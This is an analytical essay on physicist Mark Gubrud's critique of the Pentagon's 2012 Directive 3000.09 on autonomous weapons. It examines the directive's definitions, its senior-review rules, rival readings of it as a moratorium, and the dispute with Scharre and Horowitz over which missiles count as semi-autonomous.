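# Mark Gubrud's critique of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

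## What the 2012 directive says and how it was first read

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it on 21 November 2012. No government had published a policy on such weapons before. The Pentagon reissued it on 25 January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. Many early readers saw the 2012 text as a restraint on "killer robots", and some saw it as a moratorium. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued nearly the opposite in *US killer robot policy* (2013), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, saying that the directive cleared the way for such weapons. Much of the disagreement depends on definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The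 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Gubrud has a doctorate in experimental physics and in 2013 was a researcher at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to a biographical note, Gubrud (2013). He writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that he first proposed a ban in 1988, as an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, after a US Navy air defence system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. In The New Atlantis (2015), he dates two further proposals to 2002 and 2004. He was therefore already a committed opponent of the weapons the directive covers when he read it, though that doesn't show whether he read it correctly.

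### The definitions

Under the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no more human input. To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes what the directive calls human-supervised autonomous weapon systems, because a human supervisor can stop their attacks but the attacks can begin without the supervisor's consent.

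The directive's glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end, so long as a human decides which targets to attack. The category also includes fire-and-forget munitions, which find or follow a target with their own sensor after launch. For these, the crew's procedures must "maximize the probability" that the only targets within the sensor's reach when it switches on are the ones the operator chose.

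Both definitions depend on what counts as selecting a target. The directive defines this as the decision to attack one particular target or one specific group. It does not specify how precisely the operator must have identified the target, or what he or she must do to register the choice. The directive also defines autonomous weapons by their ability but semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use, so the same missile could meet both definitions. Gubrud's later dispute with the policy's defenders grew out of that overlap.

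The directive's most quoted sentence, which applies to both categories, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive repeats this phrase throughout but never defines it. It does not require a human to approve each attack, and it does not contain the words "in the loop", the usual shorthand for such approval.

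Some of the surrounding rules are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more human input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning conduct nobody foresaw that arises only in complex surroundings, and test again after any change to the system. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review but must still meet these requirements, and every weapon in either category needs a legal review.

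### Which weapons need senior review

The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance by wire. For the weapons it does cover, the approval required depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them. Three uses need only the ordinary approvals that any new weapon goes through.

Semi-autonomous weapons may apply any kind of force, including lethal force, and the directive sets no limit on their targets, so they can target people. Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend manned bases, ships, aircraft and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, but they may not select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons, supervised or not, may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (no bullets or explosives) against equipment. The directive's example is some forms of electronic attack, such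 as jamming.

A further condition applies to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones and robotic vehicles or vessels. If communications fail or degrade, the weapon must not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that loses its radio link may continue attacking the target its operator gave it, but it may not choose a new one. The rule closes off one obvious way for a remotely controlled weapon to become autonomous during a battle, when an enemy is jamming the link and the temptation to let the weapon choose its own targets is greatest.

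All other uses require senior review. Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols an area and attacks vehicles that its own software selects. Before formal development begins, three people must approve the project: the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's most senior military officer, and two under secretaries of defense, one for policy and one for weapons buying, technology and logistics. They must be satisfied that the design allows for appropriate levels of human judgment, keeps to the commander's intended time frame, and has safeguards against failure and against loss of control to outsiders. They must also be satisfied that adequate plans for testing exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

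Once the Army has built the drone, it must go back to the same three offices before fielding it. The officials, who earlier reviewed plans, must now confirm that tests have assessed how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it, that operators have adequate training and controls they can understand, and that a full legal review is complete.

| Weapon and intended use | Example | Approval needed |
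|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, any force | Armed drone under remote control; fire-and-forget missile | Ordinary approval |
| Human-supervised autonomous, defending manned bases or platforms, not selecting humans as targets | Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down incoming missiles | Ordinary approval |
| Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | Some forms of electronic attack | Ordinary approval |
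| Any other autonomous use, including lethal force against people | Drone that chooses and attacks vehicles by itself | Senior review, before formal development and again before fielding |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that could choose new targets after losing communications | Armed drone without the required safeguard | Senior review, at the same two points |

The three officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive these requirements, except the legal review, in "cases of urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive also leaves undefined. Under a separate clause, commanders in the field may not modify or use a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt uses unless the three officials have approved.

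The rule does not require the three officials to refuse any class of weapon. The weapons it covers cannot go ahead without their signatures, and it lists what they must check before signing. Whether this amounts to a restraint depends on how readily they would sign, which the text does not indicate.

### The first readings

Much of the early coverage was reassuring. Wired's headline was that a human will always decide when a robot kills. Its reporter, Spencer Ackerman, wrote that the Pentagon wanted no circumstance in which one of its machines "effectively automatizes the decision to harm a human being"; Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, quotes the line in Opinio Juris' *DOD Directive on “Autonomy in Weapons Systems”* (2012). Defense News announced that the directive "Keeps Man in the Loop", a headline listed in the references of *U.S. Department of Defense Directive on Autonomous Weapons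 Systems* (2013). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, likewise describes the directive in its *New US policy* as requiring that a human always be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The directive's text does not support this reading, because three signatures would be enough to take the human out of the individual decision.

More careful readers saw the directive as a moratorium. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, calls the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons with the possibility for certain waivers". In the accompanying press release of April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) called it the world's first such moratorium. On this reading, the directive's permission for autonomous weapons to use non-lethal force against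 equipment implies a ban on their using lethal force, senior review is a waiver of that ban, and the arrangement lasts ten years at most.

Two of those steps are weak. The paragraph on non-lethal force is one of three that list what may proceed by the ordinary route, and the next paragraph requires senior review for everything else. Human Rights Watch calls this review a waiver, but the directive uses that word only for the Deputy Secretary's power in urgent cases. The ten years came from a clause requiring the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or confirm the directive within five years. Otherwise, the directive would expire on 21 November 2022. But expiry would have removed the review requirement along with everything else, which would be odd if the clause were meant to end a moratorium, and the clause cited a general Pentagon instruction on directives. The clause is missing from the amended text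 of May 2017, in which the Department of Defense described its changes as administrative. Gubrud himself asked the Pentagon about the moratorium reading, and its spokesman denied it.

Still, the analysis was more critical than the label suggested. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, said that the policy "clearly leaves the door open" to acquiring and using lethal autonomous weapons. The review gives several reasons for still wanting a permanent ban. Officials could override the restrictions. Testing against an enemy who adapts might never prove a weapon safe for civilians. The Pentagon could export the weapons, and the policy did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which was carrying out its own drone strikes. It was also unclear what an "appropriate" level of judgment was, and whether one operator overseeing a dozen weapons would be enough. The organisation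 wanted a binding treaty because it doubted that voluntary restraint would last once other countries began to deploy such weapons.

Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reached a similar view in the same month. He credited the United States with "imposing a form of moratorium" and wrote that the directive bans lethal autonomous robots "unless certain procedures are followed". The directive does contain that exception, which makes it much weaker than a moratorium. Heyns was asking every state to declare its own moratorium, and he hoped the American example would help win support.

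Two people closer to the policy described it differently, and neither mentioned a moratorium. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013) reports that David Ochmanek, a Pentagon official responsible for force development, called the rules "flexible" and said they were not there to discourage autonomous weapons, though anyone who wanted to develop one would face a rigorous review. He added that no programme then under way would produce such a weapon, and that the directive was for once "out ahead of events". Anderson, who had argued with his fellow lawyer Matthew Waxman against a ban, was pleased for much the same reason. He wrote at Opinio Juris that under the scheme Human Rights Watch wanted, the point of reviewing a weapon during development seemed to be to find the moment at which a ban applies, whereas the Pentagon reviews whether the weapon, at its present stage, preserves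 an appropriate amount of human control.

Within days of the directive's release, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, "I'm not sure the document is so clear-cut." She thought that "appropriate levels of human judgment" left a great deal to interpretation. She also noted that only the human-supervised category guarantees a human the power to intervene, so other autonomous weapons might have no such safeguard. This goes a little too far, since the directive calls for procedures to deactivate the functions of every weapon it covers. But such procedures offer much less protection than the power to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Carpenter also doubted that limiting the machines to attacks on equipment would protect people, since a strike on a generator could kill dialysis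 patients. She concluded that the directive's drafters wanted "more ambiguity and flexibility than structure".

Gubrud's first response, *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012), appeared on 27 November 2012 and was milder than what he published ten months later. At first glance he saw a "stony rejection" of the call for a ban. On a closer look, he praised the directive because it counts a weapon as autonomous even when a human supervises it and can override it. He summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men", and he granted that it showed some sensitivity about robots that target people. But he also noticed that the directive has separate guidelines for approving the weapons it seems to hold back, which suggested to him that such approval "would not be extraordinary".

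## Gubrud's case that the directive licensed autonomous weapons

By September 2013 Gubrud had dropped most of his praise for the directive. On 20 September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published his article "US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead", which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) reposted. Gubrud argues that the directive, "far from applying the brakes", overrode a long reluctance within the military and gave developers a set procedure for getting autonomous weapons approved. The directive's text supports some parts of this argument much better than others.

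### No moratorium

Gubrud begins with a denial from Lieutenant Colonel James Gregory, the Pentagon spokesman who answered his question. Gubrud (2013), in *Foust's case for killer robots engaged*, a blog post from June, quotes Gregory as saying that the review process "doesn't really impose a moratorium on anything". In the Bulletin article, the quotation is "not a moratorium on anything" and refers to the policy as a whole. Gregory may have said both, and either way he denied that the Pentagon had suspended anything. In the June post, but not in the Bulletin article, he also points to a check, saying that the policy "mandates a review by senior defense leaders".

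Gregory also confirmed that the ten-year expiry date was routine. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, likewise told reporters in January 2023 that the department has to "reissue, update or cancel" its directives every ten years. According to Breaking Defense, he added that this one "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A moratorium would have to prohibit something, so Gubrud was right that the directive was not one. But a policy can restrain weapons development without being a moratorium, so he also needs to show that the directive doesn't do this.

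### Resistance in the military and among the public

Gubrud writes that for years before 2012, spokesmen routinely denied that the US military would even consider letting machines decide on their own to kill. Barry Watts, who favoured autonomy, wrote of "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Gubrud believes the directive overrode this reluctance. He wrote in The New Atlantis in 2015 that it was less a decision by the military than one "made for the military", and that strong proponents of autonomous weapons had created it.

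Gubrud's main evidence is a meeting that the Naval Surface Warfare Center held in Dahlgren, Virginia, on 23 September 2003. Canning (2009), in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, recalls that he and fellow engineers wanted to know what it would take to build armed machines that could "decide for themselves when to pull the trigger". Because of the legal issues, they invited lawyers from the Navy and the office of the Pentagon's General Counsel. By Gubrud's account, the lawyers assumed that robots could not obey the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. They did not think they could ever approve such a weapon.

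John Canning answered the objection by proposing to restrict what the machines could attack. His slogans were "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* explains that an armed robot would find and destroy the enemy's weapons by itself, but a human operator would control it remotely whenever the target was a person. A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch it between the two modes. This appealed partly because an operator "welded" to each robot would make a large force slow and expensive. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot air defence missile were precedents, since they already attacked "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", although Canning accepted that people might die as a secondary consequence.

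In November 2012, Gubrud summed up the directive with Canning's two slogans, but the directive is stricter than they are. Canning wanted robots to fire lethal weapons at enemy equipment on their own, while the directive requires senior review of nearly every autonomous weapon that uses bullets or explosives. Gubrud's description of the dial also goes further than Canning's slides. He says the robot would normally ask a human before endangering people but would act alone in some circumstances, whereas in the slides a human controls any attack aimed at people. He then infers that commanders in desperate combat would turn autonomy up to its highest level. They may well want to, but the directive forbids them to use a weapon outside its exempt uses without the approval of the three senior officials.

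The cancelled programmes are uneven evidence. Gubrud's most prominent example is Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that was to include networked drones and robots. Some estimates put its eventual cost as high as $300 billion. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009, after spending $16 billion. Gubrud offers no evidence that unease about autonomy contributed to the decision, and the price alone could explain it.

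Two small missiles are better examples of his point. Lockheed Martin was developing one for the Air Force and a similar one for the Army. Both were meant to search an area for targets such as tanks, rocket launchers or people and attack them without human approval. The Air Force ended its project in 2005 and turned to a larger missile with a two-way link to an operator. The Army also dropped its version and later experimented with Switchblade, a small missile that an operator can steer remotely. Both replacements allowed a human to intervene, though Gubrud acknowledges that technical doubts played a part, as well as legal and ethical ones.

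Meanwhile, others were pressing for more autonomy. T. K. Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, argued in 2001 that humans were becoming the most vulnerable part of manned systems, that enemies could disrupt the radio links to remote ones, and that war would become too fast for people to direct. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained of "material obstacles within the Department that are inhibiting the broad acceptance of autonomy". The board urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", the Federation of American Scientists reported. Carter had commissioned the board's report as an under secretary, and within months he signed the directive. This is probably Gubrud's best evidence that the policy was meant to clear those obstacles away. It isn't conclusive, because the board was writing about autonomy in Pentagon systems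 generally, and a department can want more autonomy in navigation or logistics without wanting machines to choose targets.

Some of the directive's less quoted clauses also support Gubrud's case. The Department of Defense ordered its combatant commanders to "integrate" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into their mission planning and to identify needs that such weapons might meet. It told the armed services to develop doctrine, training and "experimentation strategies" for them. Some of this was routine, since the semi-autonomous category includes many missiles already in service. But the instructions would be odd if the Pentagon wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of its arsenal.

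Lawyers still have a say, however, because weapons that need senior review must undergo a legal review that nobody can waive. That review takes place in coordination with the General Counsel, whose office the engineers had invited to Dahlgren. Charli Carpenter thought this might matter a great deal. In Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), she argued that the law of war forbids weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit, so a Pentagon that took its own reviews seriously would have to answer the human rights groups.

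A commenter who was evidently Gubrud (he thanked her for linking to his analysis) replied that the Pentagon would deny that the effects were unlimited. It would promise to use such weapons only where responsible commanders had judged the risk to civilians acceptable, for instance at sea or against other drones. The directive supports this prediction because it makes the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon responsible for using it lawfully. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier might therefore pass review if commanders use it only where there are no civilians.

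Gubrud's other evidence of resistance is a poll, which he calls the first nationwide one on the subject. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans between 10 and 12 May 2013, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Respondents read that humans pilot drones remotely but that several nations were developing robotic weapons able to make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". YouGov asked how they felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous "robotic weapons" (or, for some respondents, "lethal robots") in war. It also asked whether they supported a campaign for a global treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take human life.

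| Answer | Using the weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters by 55% to 26%, so Gubrud's "two to one" is correct. Using "killer robot" language instead of more neutral terms made no significant difference. Gubrud also reports that people closer to the military were more likely to be strongly opposed. Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) describes that pattern, with active-duty troops the most opposed. But well under 1% of American adults are on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain only a handful of them, far too few to support a claim about what soldiers think.

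The questions also didn't mention that such weapons would protect American troops, the reason supporters gave most often in the answers Carpenter had analysed by then. In 2016 Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published a survey that put a version of her question alongside others and found the public less hostile than she had. Carpenter disputed his conclusion in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The 2013 figures show that most Americans disliked the idea when they heard it described plainly, but they aren't evidence that the Pentagon defied public opinion, because Carter had signed the directive six months before anyone asked the public.

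### Three signatures and a list of conditions

Gubrud describes the directive as drawing a line at weapons that would, on their own, target people or use kinetic force against any target, but he says it "neither states nor implies that this line should not be crossed". This is a fair reading, because the directive lists five things that the three officials must ensure before formal development and six before fielding, which makes sense only if the drafters expected some weapons to be approved.

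His account of which weapons need senior review is less accurate. It leaves out the exemption for human-supervised defensive weapons, which use a great deal of kinetic force. Phalanx, for example, fires 20-millimetre shells and needs no senior review. Gubrud had described the exemption in his first analysis, so he seems to have left it out carelessly when summarising. The omission doesn't help his case, because it makes the directive appear stricter than it is. He is also right about the waiver for urgent cases, though he doesn't mention that only the Deputy Secretary, the Pentagon's second most senior official, can grant it.

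Gubrud finds the directive's conditions "not much more stringent than those that apply to any weapon system". At least one defender of the policy comes close to agreeing, writing in War on the Rocks, a national security website, that the requirements make explicit what weapons developers "should already be meeting". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous".

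These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Most of the criteria (testing, training, clear controls, legal review) are ordinary, but it is unusual to require three senior Pentagon officials to certify that they have been met, and to do so before development has properly begun. An Army office that wants a new autonomous drone has to persuade officials who have no stake in its project, and they can stop it by not signing. Gubrud concedes that "in theory" the weapons stay blocked until the officials sign.

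Gubrud's argument about testing is stronger. He argues that no mathematical analysis or field trial can find every software fault or every situation in which a complex weapon might misbehave, and that adversaries will look for those situations. The directive's rules for retesting a weapon after a change are fairly detailed. Testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work, identify any new operating state (roughly, any new mode the machine can enter) and test the weapon in that state. But they can only test the states they know about, and Gubrud is worried that they will miss some.

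The directive is inconsistent about whether its measures can prevent failures. It states in one place that they "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and Gubrud objects that asserting this doesn't make it true. Elsewhere the aim is only to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and the glossary's list of possible causes includes coding errors, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The drafters evidently knew that faults would remain. They asked for testing to a "sufficient standard" given the harm a failure could do, and left the three officials to decide what was sufficient. Gubrud proves that some risk will always remain, but this is true of any complicated weapon. He doesn't estimate how large the risk is, which he would need to do to show that it is unacceptable.

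### Judgment exercised in advance

Gubrud considers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" the centrepiece of the directive. He suspects that a commander could satisfy it merely by deciding to send out a robot, leaving the machine to pick its own targets. He presents this as a likely reading, but the directive's structure makes it close to unavoidable. Every weapon the directive covers must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and the directive also allows for the approval of weapons that select and attack targets with no further human intervention. Some weapons of that kind must therefore be able to meet the standard, and for them the human judgment has to come before the machine chooses a target. The War on the Rocks defender also accepts this, saying that humans authorise force "before a weapon is deployed".

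The two sides agree about what the phrase permits but disagree about whether judgment exercised so early is worth much. Gubrud compares a commander who sends out soldiers with one who sends out a machine. Neither knows exactly what will happen, but soldiers are themselves responsible for not shooting civilians, and a machine cannot be. The directive assigns the machine's share of the responsibility to commanders and operators, who can't foresee every situation it will meet. Gubrud expects them to blame a technical failure when something goes wrong. Joshua Foust, the blogger he was answering, had suggested that investigators could settle such cases by reading a black box and could hold programmers liable for bugs. Gubrud thought investigators would more often find a situation that nobody had anticipated, and then there might be no one to hold liable.

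Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that robots without emotions, following strict programs, could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Gubrud answered that Arkin had not solved the hard problems of recognising civilians, understanding what people in a battle are doing, and weighing military gain against harm. This objection applied to the machines of 2013, and Gubrud allowed that the limits of artificial intelligence 10, 20 or 40 years later might not be obvious. His objection about responsibility would still hold if the technology improved greatly, because a machine can't be held responsible for its mistakes.

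### The signal to industry, and the first replies

Finally, Gubrud argues that the directive "signals to developers and vendors that the Pentagon is serious about autonomous weapons", and that money for automated targeting and fire control will spur the arms industry, in the United States and elsewhere, to invest in autonomous warfare. This is plausible, because a company that had heard that lawyers would never approve its product could now read a public list of the requirements the product had to meet. But his claim was a forecast in 2013, since the article cites no contract, budget line or company statement that followed from the directive.

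The first responses were mostly about the headline. Keiper (2013) took up the subject the next day in *U.S. Policy on Robots in Warfare*, on a blog run by The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society. Two days after that, John Markoff reported in the New York Times that the American military "lags" in developing unmanned ground vehicles, and many readers took this as a rebuttal of Gubrud. Gubrud replied in *NYT warns of killer robot gap*, published by ICRAC, that nothing in Markoff's report contradicted him. He argued that ground robots were behind flying ones because crossing rough terrain is much harder than flying through empty air, and that Markoff had described the Pentagon as falling behind Google. The New Atlantis blog published a comment in which Gubrud worried that casual readers would see support for the "myth" of a moratorium, and it recommended his longer answer.

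The two accounts are indeed compatible, because Markoff was describing machines and Gubrud a policy. But if a policy of "full speed ahead" can coexist with slow progress, the phrase refers to what the Pentagon allows, and we can infer little from it about how fast development is moving. Gubrud's article is more restrained on this point than its title, because he writes that the military never intended to replace foot soldiers with autonomous lethal robots during that decade.

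### Why Gubrud thinks the direction is wrong

A reader could accept all of this and still welcome the directive, as Kenneth Anderson did. Gubrud opposes it chiefly because of the danger of an arms race. In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) argues that autonomous weapons threaten peace because they could be militarily potent, and that governments are reusing the claims that drove the Cold War to justify a robotic arms race. In June 2013, he had argued that human judgment helped the world through the crises and accidents of the nuclear standoff. If robotic forces too complex for anyone to understand confront each other, he warned, that moderating influence will be gone and "sooner or later, our luck will run out."

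This explains why the directive's greater caution about human targets never reassured him. He expected the strongest pressure to come from machines facing machines, where each side has reason to let its own react faster and the rule about people offers little protection. This argument is in tension with his point about the limits of artificial intelligence, because weapons too crude to obey the law of war would endanger civilians but might not be potent enough to drive an arms race. The two arguments are most consistent if the legal one applies to early weapons and the arms-race one to better weapons later.

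In The New Atlantis in 2015, Gubrud cited Russia and China as evidence that rivals were already reacting to the directive. He wrote that Russia set up a military robotics laboratory in 2013 in response to one the US Navy had opened the year before. In a 2014 article, Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of military industries, called on Russian companies to build robots that could gather intelligence and also strike on their own. Gubrud calls this article perhaps the closest thing to an official Russian reply to the directive. But he reports that the American achievement Rogozin cited was Big Dog, a walking robot, and the Navy laboratory opened eight months before Carter signed the directive. This is reasonable evidence that Russia was copying American technology, but weak evidence that the directive had any influence.

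Gubrud wrote that China had produced a counterpart to every type of American drone. But at a United Nations meeting in 2014, its delegation criticised an American proposal to focus on legal reviews of new weapons, arguing that countries without autonomous weapons would have nothing to review. Gubrud took this as a hint that China might support arms control.

Gubrud concluded that the United States, with only a narrow lead, should try to steer other countries away from a race. He did not ask it to disarm first. Washington could say that it would develop autonomous weapons if necessary but would prefer a treaty, and he asked why it was not even signalling interest in one. This modest proposal weakens the contrast with the directive, because a government that keeps the option open still needs rules for developing and testing the weapons, and those might look much like Carter's. The directive,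 however, does not state any preference for not having to use them.

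## The dispute over "semi-autonomous" weapons

Gubrud thought that very few weapons would need the directive's senior review, because the exempt semi-autonomous category is broad enough to include nearly all the weapons that matter. In the 2013 article that ICRAC reposted, he calls the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons "fuzzy and broken". In "Semi-autonomous and on their own", published in the Bulletin in April 2015, Gubrud (2015) places the frontier of the robot arms race "almost entirely" inside the exempt category.

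### What the operator has to do

A semi-autonomous weapon may do everything except select its targets, and the directive does not explain what selecting involves. Selection might mean a commander's decision, an operator's command to the weapon, or a "Go" in reply to a machine that has found something. The operator might specify the target by name, type, location, appearance, allegiance or behaviour. If the weapon finds a group and can attack only some of its members, it also needs a way to choose among them. Gubrud suspected that the answers to such questions would become more permissive as the technology improved.

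Some of the weapons Gubrud had in mind keep an operator at the controls but automate everything else. In 2013 he wondered whether a spoken OK, a gesture or even a signal from a neural interface would count as target selection. He thought such a weapon would need at most "a trivial modification", perhaps a hack, to work without its operator, and he wrote that at least three companies were already selling such systems. The directive forbids commanders to make that modification without approval from the three senior officials, but this rule doesn't make the change technically harder, and it doesn't bind a hacker or a foreign buyer.

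The operator of a fire-and-forget munition selects the target before launch and the weapon searches for it afterwards, so the directive relies on the crew's procedures to keep other targets out of the sensor's reach. Gubrud objects that once launched, such munitions are "de facto, fully autonomous", and that the directive sets no limit on the technology their sensors may use. A missile with a crude sensor can't tell one ship from another, so the crew has to deliver it close to its target. A missile with a better sensor can reject the wrong ships, so the crew could send it into a much larger area and still claim to have followed the rule. Gubrud sees this as "a clear path" to weapons that go on hunting missions while remaining officially semi-autonomous.

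### A missile that finds its own ship

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was developing for the Air Force and Navy, became the test case. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) describes a 2013 trial off the coast of southern California. A B-1 bomber launched the missile, and the bomber's pilots directed it at first. Halfway to its destination, it cut communication with them. It then chose which of three ships to attack, dropped to just above the water and hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter. Gubrud describes a fuller mission, drawn from a Lockheed Martin video, in which the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among those nearby and plans an approach to get past its defences. No human is in contact with the missile during this, though other missiles may be.

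At some point the missile has to identify a particular ship as its target, and Gubrud explains how a machine does this. An antenna picks up radar signals, and a lens focuses infrared light on a sensor. Both signals vary with the angle of view, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. Software compares them with a database and calculates a score for how well the ship matches the intended target. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks.

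Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the three ships score 0.60, 0.88 and 0.93. The missile rules out the first and, if its software picks the best match, attacks the third. Engineers or planners set the threshold beforehand, and no human sees the scores. With a lower threshold the missile would attack the wrong ship more often, and with a higher one it would more often fail to attack the right ship. Gubrud points out that if the threshold were complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything.

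Lockheed Martin and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that first developed the missile, told Markoff that the weapon's method of choosing targets is secret, so Gubrud describes how such a missile must work in general. That description is enough to show that the machine makes a decision in the ordinary sense of the word, because what it attacks depends on data no human has seen.

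Such decisions can also be wrong. Markoff recalls a 1988 Navy test of the older Harpoon anti-ship missile in which an Indian freighter strayed onto the range. People had chosen the target, but the missile mistook the freighter for it and hit the bridge. Although the missile carried no warhead, it killed a crew member.

At a DARPA robotics contest in December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether the new missile was an autonomous weapon, a classification that would have required senior review. They did not answer. The Pentagon later told Markoff that the missile was only semi-autonomous and that humans were sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that wrote the directive, was less definite: "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line."

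The Pentagon's classification may well be correct. The missile fits the 2012 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator picks out a ship, or a specific group of ships, before launch, even though the missile then finds the target on its own. It does not fit if the operator gives it only a stretch of sea and a list of enemy ship types. Outsiders can't tell whether the classification is right because what the operator specifies before launch is secret.

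The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System is an easier case. This was the small Air Force missile whose cancellation in 2005 Gubrud took as a sign of military reluctance. Its operator would have known what kind of target it would attack, such as a tank, but not which one. In 2013 Gubrud asked whether the directive would treat such a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous, implying that either was possible. Under the directive's definition, "autonomous" is the better fit, because "any tank in this area" is neither an individual target nor a specific group.

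### Scharre and Horowitz's defence

By then Scharre had moved to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote his fullest answer to Gubrud with Michael Horowitz, who would later run the policy at the Pentagon. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that what matters is the decision the human makes, not how clever the weapon is. A missile can have better sensors, avoid threats and plan its own route without taking over the choice of what to attack.

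Their main example is the Wren, a German homing torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship and decided to sink it before launching the torpedo, and the microphones corrected their aim. Modern air-to-air missiles work in a similar way. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) gives the example of the AMRAAM, which a pilot usually fires at an aircraft too far away to see, relying on radar data. The missile finds the aircraft with its own radar, and hardly anyone calls it an autonomous weapon.

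Scharre and Horowitz contrast these with loitering munitions, which fly a search pattern until they find a suitable target. They compare two weapons that destroy enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Its crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about, or it will probably run out of fuel and hit nothing. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and flies for at least 2.7 hours, so its crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar. Scharre and Horowitz classify the Harpy and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System as fully autonomous.

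They argue that if homing alone made a weapon autonomous, autonomous weapons would be more than 70 years old and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". A ban on that basis would also outlaw many existing weapons without clear evidence that they had done harm. Some of those weapons have reduced civilian deaths by letting armies aim at one building instead of bombing a whole city.

Much of this is persuasive. Although the machine makes a decision in both cases, recognising a ship that someone has chosen is a different task from choosing one. A commander who has chosen a ship can consider whether it is a lawful target and who else is nearby, whereas nobody would have considered the individual tank that the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System found.

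Their argument is weaker on where to draw the line. They start from the understanding that autonomous weapons, however one defines them, "generally do not exist today", and conclude that a definition covering many existing weapons must be wrong. But whether such weapons already existed was part of what Gubrud disputed. They also admit that a loitering munition may have no better sensor or algorithm than a homing missile, and that the main technical differences are flight time and the area covered. Both are matters of degree and increase with better technology.

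The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile may have to search for its target, because it is designed to fly for hundreds of miles and a warship can move 25 nautical miles in an hour from where the crew last saw it. A HARM crew needs a specific target because the missile is useless without one. That need is a safeguard, but it weakens as missiles become able to search, and Scharre and Horowitz do not say how much searching a semi-autonomous weapon may do.

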